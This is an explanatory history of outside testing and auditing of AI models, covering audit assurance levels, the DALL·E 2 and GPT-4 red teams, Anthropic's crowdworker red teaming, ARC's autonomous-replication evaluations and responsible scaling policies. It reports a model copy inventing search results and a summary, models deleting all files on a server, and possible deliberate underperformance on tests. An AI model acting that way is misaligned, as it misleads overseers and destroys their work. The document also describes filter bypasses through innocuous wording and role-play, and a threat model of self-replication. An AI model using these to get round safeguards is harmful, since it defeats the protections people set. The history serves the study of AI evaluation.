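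Drug approval was the clearest precedent for licensing based on test results. The Stanford researchers observed that AI had no regulator comparable to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs. But Raji and colleagues pointed out that the FDA had struggled to assess medical devices that use AI, and relied largely on companies' own tests with limited data from past cases. Giving an AI regulator the FDA's powers would not by itself provide the tests it would need.

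In 2020, Clark and Hadfield listed licensing as a traditional form of regulation that could require product tests before approval. Anyone drafting an AI law in 2023 could therefore have taken the basic idea of a licence from ordinary regulation. The audit proposals dealt mostly with developers' claims and with bias, privacy and security. They did not settle which abilities should keep a general-purpose model off the market, and practical tests of language models were more useful on that question.

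### Four levels of assurance in 2026

In January 2026 Brundage and a new group of co-authors, some of whom had worked on the 2020 report, published *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they would be able to detect deliberate deception.

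| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and some internal information | Abilities that only skilled elicitation reveals; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's workings, internal records and staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
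| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that no expert has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

The paper described its cost estimates as very uncertain. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Only AAL-1 was achievable in January 2026. According to the paper, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had provided one of the first examples by reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The paper forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow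 in 2027 if investment began soon.

The new paper was firmer than the 2020 report about payment and consequences. From AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it. The paper also called for a body modelled on the accounting board to supervise auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. Companies could fix problems before the auditors published. Most of the pressure to take part would come from insurers, investors and government purchasing rules, so a developer that didn't need insurance, investment or government contracts would have less reason to agree.

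The paper's main criticism of existing assessments was that they examined too small a part of a company at a single moment. It warned of "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one system leads people to a wrong conclusion about the whole company. For example, testers might find that the public version of Heron, the invented model, has strong safeguards. But the company's staff might be using a more capable version without them, or thieves might be able to copy the weights from a poorly protected server.

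Companies often updated their systems without asking outside testers to assess them again. The testers paid much more attention to models' abilities than to safeguards or how companies made decisions. Neither the testers nor the companies usually published detailed threat models, which set out who might cause harm with a system and how, so readers could not judge whether the testers had looked for the right dangers.

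## DALL·E 2 in 2022: outside experts test before the first release

DALL·E 2 generated images from typed descriptions, and the results often looked like photographs. OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team it, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). A small group of users got access in April. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's use of external red teams from this release. OpenAI had made only "preliminary risk assessments" for GPT-3 and Codex, a code-writing model.

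OpenAI published the results in a system card titled "Risks and Limitations". Three of its five authors (Miles Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry) had co-written *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, in which they expected red teams to consist mainly of a developer's own staff. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI instead picked outsiders for their knowledge of particular risks, including bias, harassment, disinformation and copyright.

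### What the testers found

The clearest findings concerned stereotypes. In the system card's examples, a request for lawyers produced men and a request for flight attendants produced women. WIRED reported in May 2022 that DALL·E 2 tended to show white men by default and to sexualise women. One tester told the magazine that eight out of eight attempts with phrases like "a photo of an angry man" had returned men of color. If white men and men of color had been equally likely, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 256. But red teamers try many phrases and report the striking ones, so the result shows that the problem existed but doesn't measure how common it was.

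Testers also got around the filters against sexual images with what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content. A filter that blocks the word "blood", for example, may let through a request for red liquid. OpenAI strengthened its defences against this trick before the release. This is the best-documented case of DALL·E 2 testers finding a specific flaw in time for the company to fix it.

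OpenAI's own researchers found that removing sexual images from the training data, partly to protect women, had led the model to produce fewer images of women in general. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. The researchers reduced both changes to about 1 percent by giving the rarer remaining images more weight in training.

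*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) traces DALL·E 2's problems to its training data as a whole. OpenAI disclosed only that some of the data came from "publicly available sources" and has declined to be more specific. The paper calls the generator "unsafe by design" because large collections of internet images are known to contain harmful material. That conclusion is hasty, since OpenAI filtered its data, but without more detail about the sources, readers of the system card could not trace a stereotype to its origin.

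### The advice OpenAI took, and the advice on faces

OpenAI followed one of the red team's main suggestions and limited the first release to trusted users. About 400 people got access, for non-commercial purposes only. They included OpenAI's employees and board members as well as academics and artists the company had picked, so well under 400 were outsiders. "This is not a product," Mira Murati, OpenAI's head of research, said of the preview, in a press report collected by the AI Incident Database.

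WIRED spoke to roughly half of the red team, and several of them had recommended releasing DALL·E 2 without the ability to generate faces. Without faces, the tool would have been of little use for faking photographs of politicians and would have shown fewer stereotypes about who is a lawyer or a criminal, but it would also have lost much of what people wanted from it.

OpenAI chose a weaker measure. It let users generate faces but asked them not to share photorealistic ones. The rule depended on users' cooperation, which was reasonable to expect from 400 hand-picked people but much less so from the public.

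Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, gave Vox two reasons for releasing a model with known biases: limited use would reveal problems that nobody could predict, and some OpenAI researchers were keen to release it because they saw competitors catching up. Vox objected that the first reason was weak when so many problems were already known. The second reason was unrelated to the test results. The system card acknowledged that the preview might encourage others to invest in similar technology, even if it did no direct harm.

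### From 400 users to anyone

On 18 May OpenAI began adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged less than 0.05 percent of those that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers had confirmed about 30 percent of the flagged images as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, there would have been fewer than about 450 confirmed violations. The figure is reassuring about deliberate abuse by a small, selected group, but it is a poor measure of bias, because biased results, such as a picture of ten male lawyers, did not break OpenAI's rules.

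Jang wrote that the request not to share realistic faces had been effective and that OpenAI planned to keep it for the current phase, but the company dropped it before the preview ended. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reported that two new safeguards had persuaded OpenAI to allow sharing. The system now blocked attempts to depict public figures, and OpenAI said that the faces the system generated were not those of real people. OpenAI also began to reject uploaded photographs containing realistic faces. These measures addressed impersonation but not stereotyped pictures of imaginary people.

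OpenAI introduced a separate fix for that in July. When a request described a person without giving race or sex, such as "firefighter", the system now produced a wider variety of people. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Researchers soon noticed that the system seemed to add words such as "black" and "female" to requests without telling the user, according to a *New Scientist* article listed in the AI Incident Database. If so, OpenAI had changed the instructions sent to the model without changing the model's own associations.

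Later in July OpenAI moved DALL·E 2 from the research preview to a beta and began inviting a million people from the waiting list. In September it removed the waiting list. Within about seven months of the red team's first tests, almost anyone could use a system that its testers had wanted to limit to trusted users. The February testers could not have examined the July safeguards, so their work was no evidence that those safeguards were good enough for a mass release.

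*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that researchers later found ways to make DALL·E 2 produce some sexual content, but it found no evidence that anyone had used the generator at scale to make fake sexual images of real people. The paper describes several safeguards that could explain this, including filtered training data, checks on requests and images, user registration and suspensions, but nobody can tell how much the red team contributed to them.

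Other developers did not have to follow OpenAI's precautions. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that rivaled DALL·E 2, for anyone to download. A person with basic programming skills and a recent graphics card could then run it at home, where OpenAI's filters and account bans did not apply.

OpenAI used outside experts again for the next version, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The testers found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI based automated tests on their requests, using GPT-4 to write many more of the same kind, and could rerun these tests on each new version. Its later video generator, Sora 2, again started with limited invitations and restricted uploads of pictures featuring a photorealistic person.

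### What changed after GPT-3

In 2021 a Vox reporter asked Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, whether it made sense that scholars were studying GPT-3 for bias while companies were already building products on it. Agarwal replied that the strategy so far had been "to have it happen in parallel", and added, "maybe that should change for future models." It changed with DALL·E 2, when OpenAI received the red team's advice while it could still decide who would get access and fix a flawed filter before anyone outside could exploit it.

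The change was in the timing of outside testing. OpenAI still chose the testers, decided which advice to follow and published the results in its own document. It set no level of bias or number of successful attacks that would have stopped the April preview. Ahmad and colleagues argue that inviting independent experts reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest, which is true compared with testing by employees alone. They also acknowledge that early access can give testers an advantage in their own research or business. Their paper concludes that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers, neither of which DALL·E 2's testers had.

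Even with a release threshold, red teaming alone would not have produced a number to compare with it. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) explains that red teaming does not measure how likely a model is to produce harmful content or how severe the harm would be. Red teaming covers many risks in little depth and provides material for more systematic tests. The DALL·E 2 exercise was therefore poorly suited to deciding whether a system was safe enough to release, though it was good at finding problems to fix.

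### The recommendation of June 2022

On 2 June 2022, OpenAI and two other developers of language models, Cohere and AI21 Labs, issued a joint recommendation, which appears in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). It has three parts:

- To prohibit misuse, developers should publish rules for users and enforce them, for example by filtering content, limiting how fast people can use a model or approving applications before launch.
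- To reduce unintended harm, they should carry out "comprehensive model evaluation", limit bias in the training data and document known weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code.
- To work with others, they should build diverse teams, seek broad input, publish lessons about safety and misuse, and treat the workers who review model outputs with respect.

The companies did not specify who should evaluate a model, whether the evaluation should finish before release, or what a developer should do about a bad result. A company could follow the recommendation without outside testers, by testing its own model after launch and publishing a list of faults. "Seek broad input" might mean bringing in an outside red team or talking to a few academics.

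This is surprising, since OpenAI, one of the document's three authors, had used an outside red team only a few months earlier. The document covered language models, and the companies wrote that they had based it on their experience offering such models through an API, so OpenAI may have seen the DALL·E 2 exercise as a separate matter. As competitors, the three may also have agreed only on practices they all already followed. They called the principles preliminary and expected them to change significantly.

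Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each wrote a statement of support. Anthropic wrote that language models had "significant inherent safety issues", Google stressed the analysis of models and training data, and Microsoft called for companies to share best practices. None of them promised to follow the recommendation or mentioned testing by outsiders. Percy Liang came closest to mentioning it, writing in support that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the end result. He directed the Stanford centre whose researchers had proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access to models.

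### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

Anthropic published the most detailed account of red teaming that year. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 people in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get a chat assistant to say harmful things. Anthropic recruited nearly all the participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

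At each turn of a conversation, the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a second model that scored how harmless a reply was. It then used the scores to build two safeguards. The first generated 16 replies and showed only the two least harmful. The second, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trained the assistant to produce replies that scored as more harmless.

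Anthropic compared these versions with a plain model and with one that had only been given examples of good behaviour, at three sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The examples made little difference. Picking from 16 replies made the assistant hardest to attack, partly because it tended to answer evasively. Larger RLHF models were more resistant, but only according to the automated score, which Anthropic had trained them to maximise. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size.

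It was hard to judge whether an attack had succeeded. When reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement on how well the attacks had worked was only 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. A rule based on the number of successful attacks would have had the same problem.

The workers were not Anthropic employees, so this was an external evaluation in a narrow sense. But they followed the company's instructions, did not know which version they were attacking, and had no say in what happened to the results. About 50 of them produced about 80 percent of the attacks. Because Mechanical Turk paid by the task, some people reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another.

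Ganguli and colleagues contrasted their crowdworkers with the experts chosen to test DALL·E 2. The researchers could not tell whether a worker who asked for bomb-making instructions knew enough to judge the answer. Nobody tried to make the models write malicious code, though the models' training data included code. Anthropic staff found that asking the assistant to play a malevolent character could defeat its safeguards, an attack missing from the published data. In 2022, the researchers suggested as future work that specialist outside organisations could red-team Anthropic's models to make up for the lack of expertise.

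The paper was unusually open, in that Anthropic released the attacks for others to study. Most organisations, the authors observed, had strong reasons to keep such findings private. The authors had worked "in isolation" and still had basic questions, including who should red-team a model and what counts as a successful attack.

### Industry practice in mid-2022

By the summer of 2022 the leading developers broadly agreed that they should look for a model's faults and disclose them, but not that they should let outsiders test it before release. DeepMind, Google's sister company, had also red-teamed a language model, and its researchers had experimented with using one language model to attack another. This made it possible to run far more tests, but the developer still controlled all of them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a study of six red-teaming exercises at several organisations,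 notes that companies did not disclose all their methods. Other developers may therefore have consulted outsiders without saying so, but this could not have set a public standard.

No law required OpenAI to have outside experts test DALL·E 2, and the company had not promised in the June recommendation to do so again. In August 2022, however, it began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

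## The Alignment Research Center's evaluation project, 2022

In the summer of 2022, while OpenAI was preparing to test GPT-4, a small team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, California, was already examining whether language models could earn money and copy themselves. ARC was a non-profit that did theoretical research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. The team later became METR, which reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage. OpenAI had been free to ignore the advice of its DALL·E 2 testers, but ARC's team wanted developers to promise in advance what they would do if a test went badly.

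### A few contractors inside a theory non-profit

Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, ran the project. Barnes reported to Paul Christiano, ARC's head, and took advice from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In July 2022 Barnes had three or four contractors and interns and wanted three to ten more. The advertisement, *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models* (2022), offered $50 an hour for at least 20 hours a week. In September the project was still looking for contractors and was also recruiting a researcher and a software engineer.

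ARC kept the project largely separate from its other research and later called the arrangement an incubation. Theorists can study how to align a very capable model without knowing when one will exist, but Barnes's team wanted to find out how far existing models were from being dangerous and to give developers measurements they could base commitments on. Barnes gave a simpler reason in an early 2023 talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, saying that it should be somebody's job to look at models and decide whether they are going to kill people, and that the team was trying to make that its job.

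### Why the team chose replication

The team worried most about an AI system seizing power on its own. Barnes argued in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023) that most technologies do limited damage when they go wrong because a person has to decide when to use them. A program that pursues a goal without supervision lacks that limit. If it can also replicate autonomously and pay for servers to run its copies, switching off one machine will not stop it.

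The team had worked through the most plausible ways the next few generations of models might cause a catastrophe. In many of them, a model at some stage gathered resources and spread across the internet. This could begin with stolen or leaked weights, or with a program that sent requests through a developer's API and might go unnoticed among millions of customers.

Replication also seemed likely to come before some of the more extreme dangers. A model that can redesign itself to become far more intelligent should first be able to make a small change to its own software without breaking it. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), the interviewer Daniel Filan argued more generally, and Barnes agreed, that a model that acts freely can be dangerous at a lower level of ability than one under tight control, and that testers should therefore look for free action first.

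If a model cannot replicate, its developer has a simple, checkable argument that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But Barnes acknowledged that a model unable to run a server might still help someone build a biological weapon, or push millions of users towards the same opinion in ordinary conversation. The team left these dangers to others because it lacked the staff.

### People playing the part of the world

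The July advertisement compared the contractors' work to simulating the environment in a text-based game. The model tried to make money and copy itself, and a contractor made up the results of its actions. Contractors also suggested better actions and explained why the model's choices were good or bad. By September the team had software in which the model proposed several next steps and either the model or a person picked one. The model could pass part of a task to another copy of itself, and the researchers could view the whole task as a tree to see where it got stuck.

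As part of the work, the testers debated which steps were both essential to gaining power and too hard for any current model, however well prompted. When they identified such a step, they tried to prove themselves wrong by finding a way around it, or a prompt, further training or a helper program that would get the model through it.

By early 2023 the team let models run commands on a real server where possible, and people stepped in when an action would be illegal, harmful or slow. If a model wrote an email to a stranger, for example, a researcher received it in the stranger's place and replied according to written instructions. This kept the experiment safe but gave the researcher some influence over the result, because a gullible reply would make the model look better at deception.

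In the same talk, Barnes described a test of text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable models available to the public. The model was asked to improve its own tools by adding an indicator of how much more text it could take in. One copy of the model sensibly asked a second copy to search the program's code for the relevant passage. The search found nothing, but the second copy reported matches and sent back an invented summary. In other tests, the model tended to delete all the files on the server it was using. Barnes doubted that fine-tuning would fix so many problems, but thought the attempt showed that a model able to succeed was no longer hard to imagine.

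The model had not refused to cooperate. Barnes considered it safe only because it was incapable, so the team focused on testing capability and left alignment tests for later. They also helped models past some of their mistakes, because a model that finishes the job after one correction is much closer to the threshold than one that is corrected and immediately fails in five new ways.

### The conditional promise

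The September recruitment material described the policy these tests were meant to support. A developer whose model reached capability threshold X would not train a larger one until it had reached alignment threshold Y. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, made a promise like this:

1. Testers start from a catastrophe and work back to the tasks a model would have to manage to cause it, such as renting a server and starting a copy of itself there.
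2. They decide what level of success on those tasks counts as reaching the threshold.
3. The developer promises that if Heron reaches the threshold, it will train nothing larger until it meets a stated standard of safety.
4. An outside auditor tests Heron and tries hard to bring out its abilities.
5. If Heron falls short of the threshold, the developer may train a somewhat larger model, and the testing begins again.

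GPT-2's partners and DALL·E 2's testers had worked without any such pass mark.

Barnes thought a company might build a catastrophic system either because it wrongly believed the system was safe or because it knew the risk but feared that a rival would build one first. A good test would help correct the mistaken belief, and a promise by all the leading companies to stop at the same point would ease the fear of rivals.

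People who disagreed about AI could still accept the same promise. A company that considered autonomous replication a distant fantasy would expect to give up nothing by signing, while a worried company would expect the promise to matter soon. Early signatures are weak evidence of a company's resolve, because the promise requires little until a model gets close to the threshold.

### Karnofsky's route from promises to law

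*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, December 2022) described how voluntary promises might become law. Researchers would develop tests for dangerous AI, and the leading companies would promise not to build or release any system the tests showed to be dangerous. Newer companies would then feel pressure to do the same, because refusing would put off employees and investors. Eventually, governments would write similar principles into regulations and treaties, and watch for projects that broke them.

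In an earlier, longer piece, Karnofsky had imagined a monitoring body that could range from a private non-profit to a treaty-backed international agency. It would follow the most advanced AI projects, endorse careful companies and, if it had the legal power, shut down dangerous work. ARC's team was arguably a very small version of the private non-profit.

In February 2023, Karnofsky urged companies in *What AI companies can do today to help* to help write standards that named a dangerous ability and the safety and security measures it would require. He thought companies' commitments should generally not be binding yet, because nobody could predict the future in enough detail. He also thought AI companies should generally not try to get governments to pay more attention to AI, partly because he feared people would conclude they should build powerful AI before anyone else did.

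Barnes's plan was similar. The team would write good standards before governments became heavily involved, persuade some friendly companies to adopt them, and then ask officials to require them. Barnes expected officials to be glad to use work that others had already done. Karnofsky likewise expected governments to hire people from the new field of testing and copy its methods.

The team wrote down the conditional promise six months before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the idea did not come from that model's test results. The team was developing tests because the policy depended on them. The essays also show that people close to the testing intended it to shape regulation, though the essays do not prove that legislators used their ideas.

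The people proposing these standards were close to the companies that would have to follow them. Barnes had worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI and owned shares in both. By 2025 he had joined Anthropic himself, as the podcast host Robert Wiblin noted. These connections help explain how a tiny team could get companies to listen. They are also a reason to want independent checks on standards drafted by companies and people close to them.

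Other writers took up the threshold as a basis for regulation. The essay *Safety standards* gave an example of a rule that a national agency could enforce: before releasing a model that can replicate autonomously, a developer must spend at least 5 percent of the model's training costs on security audits, over one month. Barnes had also argued that it was reasonable to spend a few percent of a huge training budget on checks.

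### Testing before the next model exists

Barnes thought a developer should have to pass an external evaluation before building a much larger model, not only before a release, because use by its own staff or a few early customers could be almost as risky as a public launch. For models more capable than GPT-4, Barnes wanted developers to increase the computing power used in training in fairly small steps and check the model at each one, rather than jump to a hundred times as much at once.

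Because a developer cannot test a model before it exists, it has to test its current model and judge whether the next one might cross the threshold. Suppose that a model must complete 20 steps to copy itself, with the same chance of success at each step. A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time will complete the whole task in about 12 percent of attempts (0.9²⁰). If the next model succeeds at each step 98 percent of the time, it will complete the task in about 67 percent of attempts. These figures are only illustrative, since real models can recover from some errors, but a modest improvement at each step can greatly increase a model's chance of completing the whole task.

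Testers therefore need a margin, which Barnes called a buffer. One way to get it is to test models on an easier version of the task, such as one with hints or one already divided into parts. If models usually manage the easier version well before the full task, the developer gets advance warning. In 2024 Barnes told Filan that the main obstacle was the lack of a good scale of dangerous ability, on which every step represented the same increase. Without one, researchers could not reliably predict how much closer to danger a larger training run would bring a model.

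### What a threshold can miss

Any threshold is partly arbitrary. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky illustrated the problem with a model that would cross the line if it gave a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggested a person with a college education, about $50,000, six months and no deep expertise, and said a substantial chance could mean more than 10 percent. Nothing in the example explains why the figure should be 10 percent rather than 5, and Karnofsky left open how much damage would count as catastrophic. Still, a rough line that a company has accepted beforehand is harder to move under commercial pressure than one it draws after seeing the results.

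Deciding which ability to measure is harder than setting the threshold. By 2024 the team was concentrating on whether models could do the work of AI researchers, because a model that greatly sped up AI development might soon cause every other danger. A law written in 2022 around whether models could replicate themselves might already have needed revision.

A test can also miss an ability that a model has. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, admitted on its website that its evaluations were not yet robust and that it had not fine-tuned models to correct some of their weaknesses. In 2024 Barnes still knew of no systematic way to rule out that an untried method would make a model far more capable. People can also fail such tests for odd reasons. An Anthropic research engineer scored zero on one of the team's tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work.

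A future model might also do badly on tests on purpose. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky called this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping for years. Barnes's main answer was to fine-tune the model on examples of success, because only an extraordinarily sophisticated model could keep such training from improving its score. But testers may have no examples for a task that no human can do.

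The more serious objection is that a company could use a favourable result from a weak test to justify going ahead. Barnes conceded that the tests were expensive and subjective, and that an auditor's opinion of a company might affect the result. Karnofsky accepted that companies might choose a lenient auditor or obey only the letter of a standard, but thought that even a weak standard would make careless training more awkward. He was probably right if the alternative was no test, but where a stricter law was possible, a weak standard could do harm by persuading officials that the companies already had the problem under control.

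The research was itself somewhat risky, because getting models to scam people may give others ideas or techniques. In June 2023 Barnes said the team was forming a safety board and would have to justify its experiments to the board before running them.

### Company policies after September 2023

On 26 September 2023 ARC Evals (later METR) published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, its own account of the conditional promise a developer makes in such a policy. The policy states what level of AI ability the developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to release models or train more capable ones until those protections improve. Karnofsky had worked with the team on the concept. Anthropic published the first such policy that month, according to AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had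 published their own versions by mid-2024. Karnofsky compared the three in his piece for the Carnegie Endowment.

| Developer | How it graded models | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels, loosely based on US rules for handling dangerous biological material | To pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models |
| OpenAI | Low, medium, high or critical risk in each of four categories | To release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was high or lower |
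| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose severe risks | To put release or development on hold if safeguards were not ready, or to take other steps, such as more precise early-warning tests |

OpenAI's wording came closest to a rule that an outsider could check. Google DeepMind did not say which safeguards each level required and would decide case by case. Anthropic wrote that its first area of effort was testing for biological weapons risks, which the ARC team's replication test did not cover. The form of the team's idea had therefore spread further than its original threshold.

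Reaching a threshold did not always trigger an automatic stop. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 in 2024, experts told it that strict thresholds for misuse were hard to define. It therefore set a low threshold that, if reached, would lead to discussions with experts and a close reading of transcripts. In one trial, people using Claude 3 without safeguards answered harmful biological questions slightly more accurately than people who had only internet search. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its thresholds. A low threshold provides a useful margin, but the company still decided how to interpret a worrying score.

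Outside checking was the hardest part of the plan to put into practice. ARC Evals had asked for ways for others to verify that a developer was keeping its promises and for third parties to criticise the policy. In 2024 sixteen companies pledged to set thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model. By February 2025 METR listed policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

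Karnofsky suggested a clause that would release a developer from its promise if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. This would address the complaint that careful companies would fall behind, but it would weaken the promise when competition was most intense. In 2024 he thought it was probably too early for regulators to impose specific commitments of this kind, though they could encourage companies to write their own.

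According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), Anthropic's May 2025 policy promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. By that September, the company classified its most powerful model, Claude Opus 4.1, as requiring the third of its safety levels. Anthropic met this condition, which it had set in advance, by adding safeguards and continuing its work.

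### METR in 2026

ARC Evals left ARC in December 2023 and became a separate non-profit, METR. The project, which had once advertised for part-time contractors at $50 an hour, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR planned to use the money for work including studying autonomous abilities, evaluating monitoring systems and investigating AI incidents.

In January 2025 METR argued that pre-deployment testing was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before its public release. Barnes had made this point earlier about models used inside a company, and METR's work in 2026 reflected it. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with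 a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research. It also reviewed sections on the automation of research and on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations from the risk reports Anthropic published in February and August.

METR still tests models before release. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. That same month, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents.

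## The tests of GPT-4 before its release

ARC's team studied GPT-4, a model far more capable than text-davinci-003, before most of the public could use it. OpenAI also recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for ways the model could fail or help someone do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, describes both sets of tests and is unusually frank about their limits.

### Seven months from training to launch

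| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and begins recruiting outside experts |
| Later in 2022 | Microsoft reportedly tries GPT-4 on some Bing users in India |
| February 2023 | Microsoft opens a preview of its new Bing search engine, which runs on an early version of GPT-4 |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI's own staff run attacks on the launch version |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 |

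People outside OpenAI had already used GPT-4 before its announcement, which *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) covered for Fortune. When Microsoft introduced the new Bing, it wrote that the search engine ran on a "next-generation" OpenAI language model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search, but it did not mention GPT-4. On 14 March the Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that the model was GPT-4. In a post that GeekWire quoted, he wrote that anyone who had tried the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model".

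By 7 February 2023, five weeks before GPT-4's release on 14 March, Microsoft was offering a version of the model to a limited group of ordinary users, and some of them soon had problems with it. The chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him (Fortune, 2023). Fortune also reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months earlier.

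Two later accounts connect the 2022 chatbot to GPT-4, although having used the chatbot doesn't prove that someone had used GPT-4. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarised an investigation that *The New Yorker* published in April 2026. According to the magazine, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022, although OpenAI had advised against it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's board about the Indian test.

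According to both accounts, Microsoft went ahead without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review powerful models before release, and that the board reviewed GPT-4. The board was internal to the companies, but unlike the outside testers, it was a formal check on deployment, and Microsoft apparently skipped it at least once. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot built on the unreleased model to Bing.

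The outside tests of GPT-4 were "pre-deployment" only in a loose sense. They began about half a year before the Bing preview and came before OpenAI offered GPT-4 under its own name. But the system card does not date the individual tests, so readers cannot tell which results OpenAI had when Bing's users got access. Those users also had a different version from the one OpenAI launched in March, and results for one version may not apply to another.

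### The expert red team

OpenAI looked for people with experience in particular areas of risk. They included chemists, specialists in biological and nuclear risks, and experts in cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, economics, law, education, healthcare and AI alignment. The company started with a guess about which areas were most dangerous, had the experts test those, and adjusted its plans based on what they found. It repeated the process as it added safeguards.

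The Financial Times interviewed more than a dozen of the testers. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI’s red team*, reported that each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. Most of those interviewed received about $100 an hour. If these figures held for all 50 people on the team, they would have spent between 500 and 2,000 hours, at most about one person's working year, testing a model that could write on almost any subject. Their work would have cost OpenAI between $50,000 and $200,000.

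OpenAI's system card compares two versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had trained "GPT-4-early" to follow instructions, with few safeguards, and "GPT-4-launch" to be more helpful and less harmful. The early version was close to what testers now call a helpful-only model, although it sometimes refused harmless requests. OpenAI left the raw text predictor underneath both versions out of the comparison because the experts found it hard to get useful results from. The experts used GPT-4-early and several predecessors of GPT-4-launch. OpenAI tested GPT-4-launch four days before the announcement.

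Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about 10 hours with GPT-4, mostly on a version without safeguards. Kahn wanted to know whether it was much more dangerous than Google, according to Gaulkin (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The comparison is useful because a model adds little danger if it only repeats what a search engine finds just as quickly.

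| Area | What the tests showed | What limited the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The model shortened research, in some cases by several hours | Many answers were vague, impractical or wrong, especially long ones with many steps |
| Cyberattacks | It explained some flaws in short programs and wrote convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) when given facts about the target | It was poor at turning flaws into working attacks and no better than existing tools at breaking into networks |
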